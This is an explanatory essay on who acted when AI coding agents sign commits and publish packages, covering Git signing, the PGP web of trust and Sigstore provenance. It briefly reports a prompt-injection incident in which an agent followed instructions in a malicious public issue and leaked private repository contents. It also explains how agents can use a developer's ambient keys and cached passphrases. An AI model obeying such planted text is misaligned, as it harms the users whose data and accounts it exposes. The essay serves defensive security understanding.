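# Identity and provenance for AI agents in software development

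## What a signature shows about who acted

Software projects use identity and provenance schemes to work out who made a change, who released a package and which steps produced it. Most of these schemes rely on digital signatures. Engineers designed them when the parties were people and the servers people had configured. Since 2025, AI agents have joined in large numbers. Here, an agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as opening pull requests or publishing packages, with little or no human input at each step.

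*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent as a language model running in a loop. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model a task. The model replies with requests to use tools, such as reading a file, running tests or running a Git command. The harness carries out these requests, sometimes after asking the user, and returns the results. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished. The paper estimates that 15–20% of GitHub projects had adopted such agents to some extent in 2025.

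Git is a version-control program, and GitHub is the largest website that hosts Git repositories. A repository holds a project's files and their history, which is made up of commits. Each commit records a set of changes with an author, a committer, dates and a message. Maintainers have permission to change the repository and can commit to it directly. Outsiders propose changes by opening pull requests, which a maintainer reviews and then merges or refuses. Many projects also have an automated build, a job on a server that compiles and tests the code after each change. The build may also publish the result to a package registry such as npm, from which other developers' machines download it.

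Git does not check the author of a commit. Anyone can enter any name and email address in its settings, and GitHub attributes the commit to whichever account lists that address. Commit signing is the main defence against this practice, which *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (Sharma and Kancherla, 2025) calls commit spoofing. The paper cites the malicious commits that someone pushed to the source code of the PHP language in 2021 under the names of its real developers.

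### Keys, signatures, certificates and tokens

The definitions below follow NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the specification for the US federal government. A signer has a key pair: a private key, which must stay secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. To sign a message *m*, a program combines it with the private key *sk* (most algorithms first reduce the message to a short digest, or hash). To verify, another program takes the public key *pk*, the message and the signature *s*, and accepts or rejects:

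*s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*)

Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) = accept or reject

Without the secret key *sk*, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, and any change to the message after signing makes the check fail.

In Git, the signed message is the commit itself. *Forging signed commits on GitHub* reproduces the raw text of a signed commit, which contains a "tree" line identifying the exact state of the files, an author line, a committer line and an extra header with the signature. The signature covers everything in the commit except that header, so a valid signature shows that the files, names and dates have not changed since signing. However, the commit's hash, the identifier developers use to refer to it, can still change. Ginesin (2026) showed in *Git Hash Chain Malleability* that someone without the key can turn a signed commit into another with the same content, a valid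 signature and a different hash.

A certification authority, which the verifier has to trust, issues certificates, signed statements that each bind a public key to an owner. GitHub mostly uses a simpler method, a list of the public keys that each user has uploaded. According to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*, a commit gets the badge "Verified" when its signature is valid, and for the two most common types of key, GitHub checks the signature against a key on the user's account. The badge stays even if the user later revokes the key. Sharma and Kancherla examined 60 popular repositories over five years, excluding bots and commits made on GitHub's website, and found that about 10% of commits had signatures that verified. The share was 28% in security projects and under 3% in machine learning projects.

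An access token is a secret string that a program sends with a request, and the server accepts the request no matter who sent it. Tokens and keys are both credentials. A credential is anything a party presents to prove who it is or what it may do. Pushing commits to GitHub requires a token or a login key, while signing them requires a signing key, so a thief with only the token can push commits but cannot sign them with the developer's key.

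Authentication establishes which party is making a request, in practice which key or account. Authorisation determines whether that party may do what it asks. Authorship can mean either who composed the change or who answers for it. Projects that accept AI-assisted code rely on the second meaning. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* quotes the Linux kernel's rule that only humans may add the line certifying the right to contribute, and Fedora's rule that the contributor is always the author and fully accountable.

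A digital signature is evidence for authentication, but people often read it as evidence of authorship. The UK Home Office's *SEGAS-00009 Signing code commits* (2024), a standard for its own developers, says signing lets anyone verify cryptographically that the developer "authored and signed" the commit. The confusion may come from handwritten signatures, which imply that the signer has read and agreed to the document. A digital signature is a "something you have" process, as a contributor to *Misc AADS & X9.59 Discussions* put it, so it shows possession of the signing key.

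### Five situations

A commit or a release can reach a project in at least these five ways:

- A person acts through their own account.
- An agent acts with its own declared credential. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has done this since April 2026. It signs every commit it makes, as GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) announced, and the commit lists Copilot as author and the person who set the task as co-author.
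- An undeclared agent acts through an account that passes for a person's, or leaves no record of its part in the work. Intent to deceive is not necessary. Some agents simply work under the human user's login, as *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found when sorting GitHub activity by agent.
- An attacker uses someone else's account, token or build pipeline, which makes it a compromised account. The security company StepSecurity traced one such campaign to GlassWorm, malware hidden in code-editor extensions, which collected developers' GitHub tokens so that the attacker could push malicious code into all of their repositories.
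- A rightful holder means harm, for example a maintainer who publishes a sabotaged release with their own key.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 incident in which a stranger posted a malicious issue in a public repository. An agent read the issue, followed its instructions, and copied the contents of private repositories into a public pull request. The agent used the correct token, which the user had willingly given it, but the instructions came from an attacker.

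### The argument

The difficulty for any scheme built on signatures can be put in four lines:

1. Someone checking a signature has only the message, the signature and the certificate (or another record that ties the public key to a name).
2. An agent working in a person's session can often use that person's private key.
3. So can a thief who has copied the key or runs code on the machine that holds it.
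4. Therefore a valid signature alone cannot show whether the person, the agent or the thief made it.

A digital signature on Alice's message proves only that her private key signed it. Ellison and Schneier (2000) made this point in *Risks of PKI*, arguing against the claim that a signer cannot credibly deny a signature. They noted that malicious code on Alice's computer can sign with her key without her knowledge. They were concerned with intruders, but the program using her key may now be a coding agent that she installed and asked to commit on her behalf.

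The conclusion follows from the premises, so any objection must be to the premises. The identity of whoever starts the signing program is not an input to Sign, so the output of Verify cannot show who it was. Under EdDSA, one of the algorithms in the NIST standard, the same key and message give the same signature bit for bit. Ordinary ECDSA uses a fresh random number each time, so two signatures on one message differ, but two signatures that Alice makes herself differ just as much.

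Before calling a signature valid, NIST requires more than the mathematical check. The verifier also needs assurance that the claimed signer owns the key pair, that the owner possesses the private key, and that the public key is well formed. Without the ownership check, anyone could generate a key pair, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. Given all these assurances, NIST concludes that the owner "really signed the message". That conclusion also assumes that nobody else could use the key, which the assurances don't establish, because someone else may possess the key too. NIST tells owners to guard their private keys, but a verifier can't see whether they did.

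According to Ganesan, agents inherit whatever is in the developer's environment, such as login keys, GitHub tokens and cloud profiles. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) uses the term ambient authority for the same situation with skills, the add-on instructions and scripts that extend an agent. An installed skill has all the privileges of the program that runs it, without anyone explicitly granting it individual credentials. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns staff that Anthropic's coding agent comes with no file restrictions configured, so it can reach authentication keys once it runs a shell command. The sandbox confines the agent's shell commands, but according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, by default they can still read the entire computer except certain denied directories. Users can add folders to the denied list.

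An agent can sign a commit without reading the key, by running the ordinary Git command, which calls the signing program. A passphrase on the key may not prevent this. Ryabitsev's *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide* explains that GnuPG, the common signing tool, remembers a passphrase for ten minutes after each use, up to half an hour in total. An agent that commits within that window signs without a prompt.

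The premise is often true because of these defaults, but there are exceptions. In the manual mode of Anthropic's agent, the user has to approve commands that change the system, so a person may at least see a commit before it is made. When an agent runs on a vendor's servers, the developer's signing key is normally not available to it.

A thief who steals a developer's signing key can sign commits as that developer, but a thief with only an access token leaves unsigned commits, which a project that requires signatures will notice. According to StepSecurity, GlassWorm stole tokens. Ryabitsev accordingly claims only that signing makes impersonation nearly impossible for people without access to the key. Even so, an attacker can sometimes get a "Verified" badge without stealing a signing key. GitHub signs commits made through its website with its own key, so controlling a logged-in session is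 enough. GitHub also checks signatures against the keys on an account, so an attacker who can add a key to that account may sign with their own. After someone force-pushed to repositories of the Plone project, overwriting their history, van Rees (2026), in *Security incident on plone GitHub org with force pushes*, advised all developers to check their accounts regularly for tokens or security keys they did not recognise.

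### One commit made three ways

Suppose Alice maintains a small library. Her signing key is on her laptop, the public key is on her GitHub account, and she typed her passphrase a few minutes ago. A new signed commit changes one line, the version of a package the library depends on. Alice might have made the change and run the signing command herself. She might have asked her coding agent to update the package, and the agent, running outside any sandbox, edited the line and ran the same command. Or malware hidden in an extension might have done both, choosing a version that contains a backdoor.

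| | Alice | Her coding agent | Malware on her laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the new version | Alice | The agent, at her request | The attacker |
| Whether Alice read the change | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| Author and committer lines | Alice | Alice | Alice |
| Key that signs | Alice's | Alice's | Alice's |
| Result of the check | Good signature, Alice's key | Good signature, Alice's key | Good signature, Alice's key |
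| Badge on GitHub | Verified | Verified | Verified |
| Account that pushes | Alice's | Alice's | Alice's |

If the harmful version were also the newest one, the agent might well have picked it. With the same timestamps and an EdDSA key, the agent's commit and the malware's would then be identical. In any case, a verifier gets little information from Git. Slides from FOSDEM, an open-source conference, show the output for a signed commit, which consists of the time of signing, the key's fingerprint and the verification result. An agent may add a line naming itself to the commit message, but the user can switch that off, and malware can add the same line.

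Some malware works from this position. OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious packages, describes a campaign named PolinRider in which a script runs on the infected machine and pushes with access the developer had already authorised, so nothing looks like an intrusion.

### What would break the argument

The premise about agents would no longer hold if the agent could neither copy nor use the key. A smartcard holds the private key on its own chip and signs there, so the laptop's operating system can never extract it, which makes copying very hard. But an agent can still easily request signatures while the card is plugged in and unlocked, which is why some hardware keys also require a touch for each signature. Even then, as Ellison and Schneier saw, malicious code can wait until Alice approves something and have its own message signed in place of hers.

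Cloud sessions also separate holding a credential from using it. According to Anthropic's *How we approach security*, the agent in an Anthropic-hosted session has only a limited credential, which a proxy outside the sandbox exchanges for the user's real GitHub token. The agent never sees that token, so it cannot leak it, and it can push only to the branch it is working on. But its pushes still go out under the user's token.

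Ganesan would go further and give each agent its own hardware-held keys, one per service. A separate program would sign with them only within limits a named human has approved. He has not built a full implementation of this design, and it would distinguish the agent's actions from the person's only if the agent cannot also access the person's own key.

A truthful check at enrolment, when someone ties a key to a name, would also let a signature serve as evidence that a particular agent acted. The NIST standard allows the owner of a key to be a device or a process, so an issuer can certify that a key belongs to an agent. The Copilot agent comes close to this already, since GitHub runs both the agent and the site that checks its signatures, and a valid signature there is good evidence that the agent acted. But a signature from a key honestly enrolled as Alice's is no evidence that an agent did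 not act, because enrolment happens once and another person or program could use the key at any time afterwards.

The remaining evidence about who acted comes from outside the signature. Copilot's commits link to the logs of the session that produced them, as GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) explains. Sharma and Kancherla propose using GitHub's record of events to identify who owns a commit, which would catch a spoofer who pushes from his own account under Alice's name. That record would not distinguish the three commits above, because all of them are pushed from Alice's laptop through her account. Only a record made on the laptop could tell them apart, and malware with her privileges may be able to edit it.

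The code itself gives weaker clues. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on 7.8 million commits after removing every explicit mark of an agent. Agents made about 6% of the test commits, and one in three of the commits flagged by the best detector was an agent's. That is about five times better than chance, but far too unreliable to justify accusing anyone. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the study counted commits without a recognised mark as human, and undeclared agents presumably made some of them.

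Signatures, enrolment checks and logs do not detect a maintainer who means harm. The maintainer kept control of the key and enrolled truthfully, and the logs will match the signature, so someone has to read the code to find the harmful change.

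## The web of trust and why it saw little use

Anyone who checks a signature needs a public key and has to know whose key it is. GitHub identifies the owner from its own list of uploaded keys, so people who rely on the "Verified" badge rely on GitHub. PGP, an encryption program from 1991, needs no company in the middle. Its users sign one another's public keys, and the program uses those signatures to determine whether to accept a stranger's key. The resulting network is called the web of trust.

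PGP's author, Philip Zimmermann, was a peace activist. *SoK* (Halpin, 2020) recounts that he published the source code while the US government was trying to restrict strong encryption. PGP's formats later became a public standard, OpenPGP, and most programs that use it came to depend on the signing tool GnuPG. *OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Walfield, 2022) describes the intended users as grass-roots activists who are not always willing to trust a central authority. This audience accounts for much of the design, including how much work it leaves to each user.

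### How GnuPG decides that a key is valid

An OpenPGP key carries one or more user IDs, usually a name and an email address, and anyone can create a key with any user ID. To certify a key is to sign it together with a user ID, as a statement that the signer is convinced the two belong together.

Suppose Bob uses Alice's library and wants to check the signature on her latest release, but has never met her. GnuPG can still assess whether the key is hers by combining the certifications on it, which are normally public, with Bob's private settings. For each person whose key he holds, Bob can record how far he relies on that person to check other people's keys before signing them. The relevant settings are full trust and marginal trust. They are separate from validity, which is GnuPG's conclusion that a key belongs to the person named on it. Bob may be certain that a key is Dave's and still suspect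 that Dave signs other people's keys without checking them.

A key that Bob has signed himself is valid. For any other key, GnuPG looks at the signatures from keys that are already valid. Let *F* be the number of signers who have Bob's full trust, *M* the number who have his marginal trust, and *d* the number of steps back to Bob's own key. The key is valid if

(*F* ≥ 1 or *M* ≥ 3) and *d* ≤ 5

These are GnuPG's default thresholds, and Bob can change them. *Support gpg's `--marginals-needed` option*, a request to the developers of another OpenPGP program, quotes the defaults from the manual. GnuPG starts from Bob's key and works outwards, because a signature counts only once the signer's own key is valid.

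Now let Bob have met Carol, Dave, Erin and Frank and signed their keys. He trusts Carol fully and the other three marginally. The keyservers, which are public directories of keys, show him four more keys with these signatures:

| Key | Signed by | *F* | *M* | *d* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | Carol | 1 | 0 | 2 | Valid |
| Ivan | Dave, Erin, Frank | 0 | 3 | 2 | Valid |
| Heidi | Dave, Erin | 0 | 2 | 2 | Not valid |
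| Alice | Grace, Heidi | 0 | 0 | 3 | Not valid |

A chain of signatures runs from Bob to Alice through Carol and Grace, but GnuPG still does not accept Alice's key as valid. It accepts that Grace's key is hers, but Bob has not recorded how far he trusts her to check other people's keys, so GnuPG ignores her signature. If he gave her full trust, Alice's key would become valid at three steps. However, he has never met Grace either, so he would have to make up the rating. Heidi's signature does not help, because her own key is one marginal signature short of being valid. Even if Frank signed Heidi's key, and Bob then gave both Heidi and Grace marginal trust, *M* for Alice's key would only reach 2.

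A different program can give a different answer for the same graph. Walfield's draft sets out the rules of Sequoia, a newer OpenPGP program, in which each certification has a trust amount: 120 for full trust and, by custom, 60 for partial trust. A path is worth the smallest amount along it. Sequoia adds the amounts from separate paths, as in a maximum-flow calculation, and accepts a key if the total reaches 120. Heidi's key gets 60 through Dave and 60 through Erin, so Sequoia would accept it where GnuPG does not. According to Walfield, PGP and GnuPG also differ from each other, and neither documents its rules. Adding the paths assumes that their evidence is independent. If Dave and Erin had checked the same forged passport, the total would still be 120.

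OpenPGP also lets Bob delegate the choice of certifiers. He can certify Carol with a trust depth of 2, which allows her to appoint other certifiers on his behalf. If she appoints Grace, Sequoia accepts Alice's key without Bob having to judge Grace himself. He then depends on Carol's judgement of people as well as her care in checking passports.

Distance is a further obstacle. Holschuh (2011) cites 2008 figures for the "strong set", the largest group of keys in which signatures lead from every key to every other. The average distance between keys was 6.3 steps, beyond GnuPG's limit of 5. Of the 50 best-connected keys, 38 belonged to people in the Debian project, which produces a Linux distribution. *Trust transitivity in social networks* (2010) examined a copy of the keyservers' data from November 2009 and puts the strong set at about 40,000 keys, with an average of 7.6 signatures each. The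 remaining keys had too few connections for anyone to infer trust from them. Even 5 steps may be too many. In *disjunct paths*, a 2005 mailing-list discussion, David Shaw of GnuPG remarked that one step is easy but that further out "you just don't know the people any longer".

### What key signing asks of people

In 2011, after intruders broke into kernel.org, the site that hosts the Linux kernel's source code, the kernel's developers set out to build their own web of trust. According to the call reproduced by LWN, a Linux news site, they were to get signatures from as many colleagues as they could meet in person. They could check a key by telephone only if they knew each other well enough to testify in court to the other's identity. *Python PGP proposal poses packaging puzzles* (Brockmeier, 2024) describes the usual form of such meetings, the key-signing party, where people examine each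 other's passports, write down key fingerprints (short digests that identify a key) and sign the keys afterwards.

Signing the keys at home after a session takes some effort. BayLibre's *PGP keysigning* gives instructions for participants in a session at the 2026 Embedded Recipes conference. The instructions use a program called caff, which signs each key and mails the signature to the address on the key, so that only someone who controls that mailbox receives it. By default caff relies on a mail server on the user's own computer, which most computers no longer have, and one suggested workaround leaves the user's mail password in a plain text file.

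When people take this much care, a certification is better evidence than an entry in GitHub's list, because someone has checked a face and a document and tested a mailbox. But like any check at enrolment, it cannot show who uses the key afterwards. If Alice keeps the part of her key that certifies other keys on her laptop, an agent or a thief with access to the laptop could certify new keys, and anyone who had chosen Alice as an introducer would count those certifications.

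Not everyone checked keys carefully. Jon Masters, a kernel developer, had stopped going to key-signing parties because he thought them "mostly a show". Halasa (2011), replying to him in *kernel.org status*, pointed to other weaknesses, such as people checking fingerprints against a keyserver. A match there proves little, since anyone can upload a key.

Research on PGP's usability began with *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999), which gave twelve people, generally educated and experienced with email, 90 minutes to sign and encrypt a message with PGP 5.0. Only a third managed it, according to *The Value of User-Visible Internet Cryptography* (2013). *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt* (Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) had pairs of participants in a laboratory write to each other using Mailvelope, a PGP program that works inside ordinary webmail. It concluded that modern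 PGP tools were still "unusable for the masses". In the survey in *Secure Email* (2021), 60% of participants had never heard of PGP and 24% used it. The rest of the web of trust depends on users comparing fingerprints, but only 20% always did and 35% never did, presumably among just the participants who knew PGP.

*Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) objects that this whole line of work studied people writing email, and that software developers should do better. An expert's testimony is therefore more useful here than another laboratory study. In *I'm giving up on PGP*, Valsorda says he travelled two hours by train to get his first signature from the strong set, went to key-signing parties on several continents, organised a couple himself, and got a signature from the best-connected key of all. He never managed to validate a key through the web of trust, and he is almost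 sure that the people who wrote to him had simply taken the best-looking key from a keyserver. This is one person's experience, but a lack of skill or interest cannot explain it.

He describes something close to trust on first use, in which a program accepts the first key it sees for a name and raises an alarm if the key later changes. *A Protocol for Solving Certificate Poisoning for the OpenPGP Keyserver Network* (Wolf and Ortega-Arjona, 2024) calls this model weaker than the web of trust and notes that it has become the usual one in messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal. It requires no work from the user at the start, whereas OpenPGP users have to choose their own roots of trust before the calculation can begin. *The State of the Keyservers in 2024*, by the operator of the pgpkeys.eu keyserver, describes this extra work as one of the main reasons for OpenPGP's low adoption. Web browsers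 avoid the problem because their vendors choose the certification authorities for everyone.

### Keyservers

Even a user who is willing to do the work must first find the key. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) looked up about 3,800 signing keys on eight public keyservers and found that only four of the servers worked reliably. The best-known server, at MIT, often timed out. Small projects have similar trouble publishing keys. In *Issue 2551279* (2023), rouilj, a developer of the issue tracker Roundup, uploaded a renewed key to MIT's server, searched for it immediately, and still got the old one, which was about to expire. He also found that somebody had accidentally signed a number of releases with the wrong key.

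The keyservers' main weakness was how they handled signatures. Wolf and Ortega-Arjona explain that the servers of the SKS network synchronised by gossip, each passing on whatever its neighbours lacked, so that no government could force a key out of circulation. Anyone could upload anything, including a signature on someone else's key, and it could not be deleted permanently because the other servers would send it back. The OpenPGP standard sets no limit on the number of signatures a key may carry.

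An attacker therefore needs only to generate throwaway keys, sign the victim's key with all of them and upload the result. Each signature adds roughly 500 bytes, so 10,000 of them add about 5 megabytes to a key of a few kilobytes. Wolf and Ortega-Arjona estimate that a modern computer can generate that many keys in minutes. For comparison, the most heavily signed of the 909 keys in Debian's keyring had 683 signatures and took up 376 kilobytes.

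In June 2019 someone flooded the keys of two people active in OpenPGP, Robert J. Hansen and Daniel Kahn Gillmor, with signatures. One of the keys ended up with nearly 150,000, according to Decipher's *OpenPGP certificate attack worries experts*. Kahn Gillmor's own key had about 55,000 and had grown to 17 megabytes. His *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding* describes what broke. GnuPG could usually no longer import his key from the keyservers. On a machine that already held the flooded key, checking the signature on a single Git tag, which projects use to mark a release, took 145 seconds of processor time instead of less than one.

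A victim can create a new key, but it has no certifications until his friends meet him and sign it, and the attacker can then repeat the attack in minutes. Neal (2019), writing for the Sequoia project, concluded that nobody could prevent flooding without redesigning the SKS servers. Hansen said in PortSwigger's *Long-feared attack blows apart fragile system of trust* that the design had seemed sound in the early 1990s and that its problems had been known for well over a decade.

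The remedy for flooding did more harm to the web of trust than the attack itself. Kahn Gillmor recommended a newly launched keyserver that confirms email addresses with their owners and does not distribute other people's signatures. This stops flooding completely, but when Bob fetches Alice's key from such a server, he receives no certifications for GnuPG to count. As a compromise, Wolf and Ortega-Arjona propose that servers pass on a third party's signature only if the key's owner has approved it. After the old pool of servers shut down in June 2021, independent teams kept a synchronising network running on newer software, according to pgpkeys.eu.

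Flooding mainly removed the public infrastructure that any revival of the web of trust would have needed. It cannot explain why so few people used the web of trust before 2019, and most of the evidence of low use is from before then.

### Keys that have to last

Collecting signatures takes years and a new key starts with none, so the web of trust encourages people to keep one key as long as possible. This is Valsorda's main complaint, because a long-term key is only as safe as the least safe thing its owner has ever done with it, such as leaving the hardware token that holds it in a hotel room. Someone who suspects theft should discard the key at once, but would lose its signatures by doing so, which is a reason to keep it.

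Signatures also become less secure as attacks on hash functions improve. A signer signs a digest of the data, and for many years that digest often came from SHA-1. Researchers can now construct two different inputs with the same SHA-1 digest. Verbücheln (2026), in *Many vulnerabilities in GnuPG*, explains that an attacker can prepare two identities with the same digest, have people sign one, and use the signature for the other. He was answering Jacob Bachmeyer, who held that OpenPGP is safe as long as nobody can find a match for a digest that somebody else has produced. That is true when signers write the document themselves, but not when they sign keys, because a stranger supplies the data.

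Software has begun to refuse SHA-1 signatures. *bug#891* (Abrecht, 2025) discusses an error message that gives 1 February 2026 as the date from which the program issuing it no longer accepts SHA-1 as secure. Certifications made before anyone could compute two inputs with the same SHA-1 hash are probably still trustworthy evidence, but a program that refuses SHA-1 outright discards them too.

Every certification also reveals that two people know each other or have at least met. *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* (2026), from LF Decentralized Trust, a part of the Linux Foundation, lists this as one of the model's two major problems, because the graph is useful only if it is public and people often have reasons to keep some relationships private. Walfield points out that certifications need not be public, but a private one does not help a stranger like Bob. It is hard to say whether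 this kept many people away. The participants in *Secure Email* complained that their correspondents did not use PGP and that keys were hard to find, but none mentioned the graph. Still, a permanent public list of contacts would be a serious problem for the activists the design was meant to serve.

### From a name to a package

Even if all of this had worked and Bob had used GnuPG to confirm that the key was Alice's, he would still not know whether Alice may release the package he is about to install. The web of trust links names to keys but contains no information about packages. Donald Stufft, an administrator of the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main registry for Python software, made this argument in 2016, and Finney quotes it in *GnuPG signatures on PyPI*. A valid signature from Stufft on a project that is not his should count for no more than an invalid one, but GnuPG only distinguishes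 trusted keys from untrusted ones.

Somebody therefore has to keep a list of which key may sign which package. Stufft knew of only one tool that checked PyPI's signatures, Debian's uscan, whose list is a file that a Debian maintainer fills in by hand. In the thread *PyPI and GPG Signatures* (Warsaw, 2016), he added that when a check fails, it was not unusual for Debian's maintainers to switch it off or accept whatever the new key is. In the later thread *GnuPG signatures on PyPI*, Glyph Lefkowitz called the file a terrible mechanism but saw one benefit, that a person at least looks at the keys and may notice an odd change. He argued that if Debian fetched the list from PyPI instead, it would get the same assurance that the encrypted connection to PyPI already gives.

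This seems to me the most serious difficulty, because it leaves little use for the web of trust. Someone who writes the list by hand can put Alice's key on it directly, and after that nobody needs a path to her key. If the list comes from the registry, its users are trusting the registry. Signatures from friends could help only when someone first adds a key or replaces one.

### The PyPI audit

PyPI accepted PGP signatures alongside packages for many years but stopped in May 2023. Stufft's *Removing PGP from PyPI* gave the results of an audit as the reason. Over three years, 1,069 different keys had produced about 50,000 signatures. About 30% of the keys were not on any major public keyserver, and nearly half of the rest failed the audit for other reasons. That left 36% of all keys, or about 385, that a user could "meaningfully" verify, which Stufft defined as having a valid signature, an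 unexpired key, and identity information that could show whether it was the right key. Even if those 385 keys had made all 50,000 signatures, the signatures would have covered only 0.3% of the files uploaded in that period.

The test was lenient because it did not check whether any path of certifications led from a user to the key. The web of trust could therefore have validated at most 36%, and the true share was probably far lower.

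A participant in *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*, the discussion that followed the announcement, found signatures on 4% of uploads in 2016 but did not check how many were valid. The fall from 4% to 0.3% may overstate how many signers gave up, because many new unsigned packages would also lower the share. PyPI also contributed to the fall by playing down PGP from March 2018 and removing signatures from its web pages. In the same discussion, a member of the OpenStack project explained that its developers had long published their signatures on a separate site because PyPI's administrators kept talking about dropping them. Maven Central, the main registry for Java, has required PGP signatures since 2005, and signing is common there. Developers will evidently sign with PGP when a registry requires it, whether or not anyone checks the signatures.

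One objector in the same discussion thought the percentages were irrelevant because some users had a small set of packages whose signers they had verified themselves, and PyPI was taking that away. This is a fair complaint about the decision, but the users he described had checked particular keys by their own means, so they were using signatures but hardly using the web of trust.

### Where it lasted

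In December 2025 the cryptographer Peter Gutmann asked on a security mailing list whether anything actually uses the "cobweb of trust". *Many vulnerabilities in GnuPG* (Funk, 2025) records the two answers he got, Debian and the Linux kernel. Debian admits new members only after they join the web of trust, and its annual conference still held a key-signing party in 2024. The kernel requires two other kernel developers to sign each developer's key.

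The kernel project's reasons go back to the break-in of 2011. Since then, according to Ryabitsev, its administrators have assumed that an attacker may control any part of their servers at any time, and have trusted developers' keys instead. This arrangement has caught irregularities. In *Zack's Kernel News*, Brown recounts how Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, refused security patches from Kees Cook, a well-known developer. The patches looked fine to Torvalds, but the key was neither Cook's usual one nor the one in the project's key repository.

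Torvalds routinely checks less than the theory suggests. In April 2026 the developer Dan Williams sent him a pull request, partly to test whether he had Williams's key with its new email address. In *Trusted Security Manager (PCIe TSM) Update for 7.1*, Torvalds (2026) replied that he did not have it and never compares addresses anyway. He wants the signature to be valid "and from a key I know". The address is part of the user ID, which is what other developers certify when they sign a key. For Torvalds, those certifications matter when a key enters the repository, and after that he recognises the key.

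That repository needs frequent maintenance. The change log of *Kernel developers PGP keys* shows Ryabitsev and Uwe Kleine-König adding, renewing and updating keys every few days in 2026, and *ukleinek's fork of pgpkeys.git* includes a new script that warns developers before their keys expire.

Old signatures are a larger problem. In *The PGP Web of Trust in the kernel and SHA-1*, Kleine-König pointed out that much of the kernel's network dates from the years when SHA-1 was normal. If programs ignore SHA-1 signatures, fewer paths connect the developers, and some of the remaining paths are longer. When he changed the project's tool to ignore them, his own trust path thinned out, and he said others fared worse. The only fix is for people to meet and sign again, and he invited developers to a key-signing session at a conference in Nice.

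Both communities are small, their members meet regularly, and both keep a central list of keys, so being on the list amounts to permission. The list provides the link between a name and a package that PyPI lacked, but it also makes the communities less decentralised than the original idea, since a few people edit it. LF Decentralized Trust doubts that hundreds of other projects could justify the manual effort. *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* (Reed, Gore and Montgomery, 2026) proposes replacing the kernel's web of trust with credentials that prove someone is a real person.

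Defenders of PGP answer that the alternatives have drawbacks too. Sigstore, the best-known alternative, ties signatures to a login instead of a lasting key. By default it relies on a handful of providers such as GitHub, Google and Microsoft, which Brockmeier lists among its downsides. One reader commented on his article that the point of the web of trust is that users decide for themselves whom to trust, whereas a large company can change its mind or receive a secret government order. Another replied that thieves can use a stolen PGP key more or less indefinitely, while cloud providers enforce two-factor login and look for unusual activity.

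*Best practices for signature verifcation* (Nurpmeso, 2025) quotes Simon Josefsson's survey of the options. Josefsson thinks the alternatives to GnuPG are in a seriously worse state and fears that hurrying people away from it will weaken their security. He keeps his own keys on a hardware device and has begun to add a second signature from a newer system that records signatures in a public log. His argument is for GnuPG as a signing tool and does not depend on anyone using the web of trust.

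## How keyless signing and build provenance work

Sigstore, an alternative to PGP, can tie a signature to a login or to a build job. In both cases a program creates a key pair, signs with it within minutes and discards it, a method known as keyless signing. The project began at Red Hat as a way to sign container images and, according to Brockmeier, now belongs to the Open Source Security Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation. Build provenance is an attestation, a signed statement of fact, that names the source repository, the build system and the steps that produced a package.

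Suppose Alice releases version 2.4.0 of her library on npm this way. Her repository contains a workflow file, release.yml, with instructions for GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service. When someone pushes a version tag, GitHub starts a new virtual machine, which fetches the code, installs the packages it depends on, runs the tests and publishes the result.

### From a build job to a logged signature

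The job proves its identity with OpenID Connect (OIDC), the protocol behind many "sign in with Google" buttons. An identity provider signs a short-lived token containing claims about the party that requested it, and other services check the token with the provider's public key. Here GitHub is the provider, and the token is a workload identity, an identity for a running program instead of a person. GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* lists the claims, which include the audience (the service that should accept the token), the expiry time, the repository, the workflow file, and the event and account that started the run. A job can request a token only if its workflow grants the permission `id-token: write`.

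The job exchanges this token for a certificate from Fulcio, Sigstore's certification authority. Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview* describes the steps:

1. The signing program creates a key pair in memory. It sends Fulcio the token, the public key and a signature, made with the new private key, on the token's subject, the claim that identifies the job.
2. Fulcio downloads the identity provider's public keys and checks the token.
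3. Fulcio checks the signature on the subject, which proves that the program holds the private key.
4. Fulcio writes the public key and the job's identity into a certificate valid for minutes. For a GitHub job, the identity is the address of the workflow file with its branch or tag.
5. Fulcio enters a preliminary version of the certificate in a public log of certificates. The log returns a signed promise of inclusion, which Fulcio puts into the final certificate.

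The program now signs the package, or a statement containing the package's hash, and sends the signature and certificate to a separate public log, Rekor. Bob may install the package a year later, after the certificate has expired. Rekor's signed timestamp lets him check that the signature was made during the minutes when the certificate was valid, so Sigstore needs no system for revoking certificates.

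Rekor keeps its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single value remains, the root:

parent = H(left child ‖ right child)

Here H is a hash function and ‖ joins two values. Changing any entry changes the root, and Rekor periodically signs the root together with the time. To prove that a tree of *n* entries contains a particular entry, Rekor supplies about log₂ *n* hashes, roughly 30 for a billion entries, from which anyone can recompute the root. A similar proof shows that a newer tree contains all of an older one, so an outsider who has kept an old root can detect the operator altering or removing an entry.

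### Trusted publishing

The job also needs permission to publish on npm, which the signature does not give. Build jobs used to get that permission from a long-lived access token stored in their settings. With trusted publishing, the registry accepts releases from a named workflow, with no stored secret. According to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025), Alice sets this up once by entering the repository's owner and name, the workflow's filename and an environment, which is a named set of deployment rules on GitHub. Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023) points out that all of this information is public, so a thief gains nothing by reading it.

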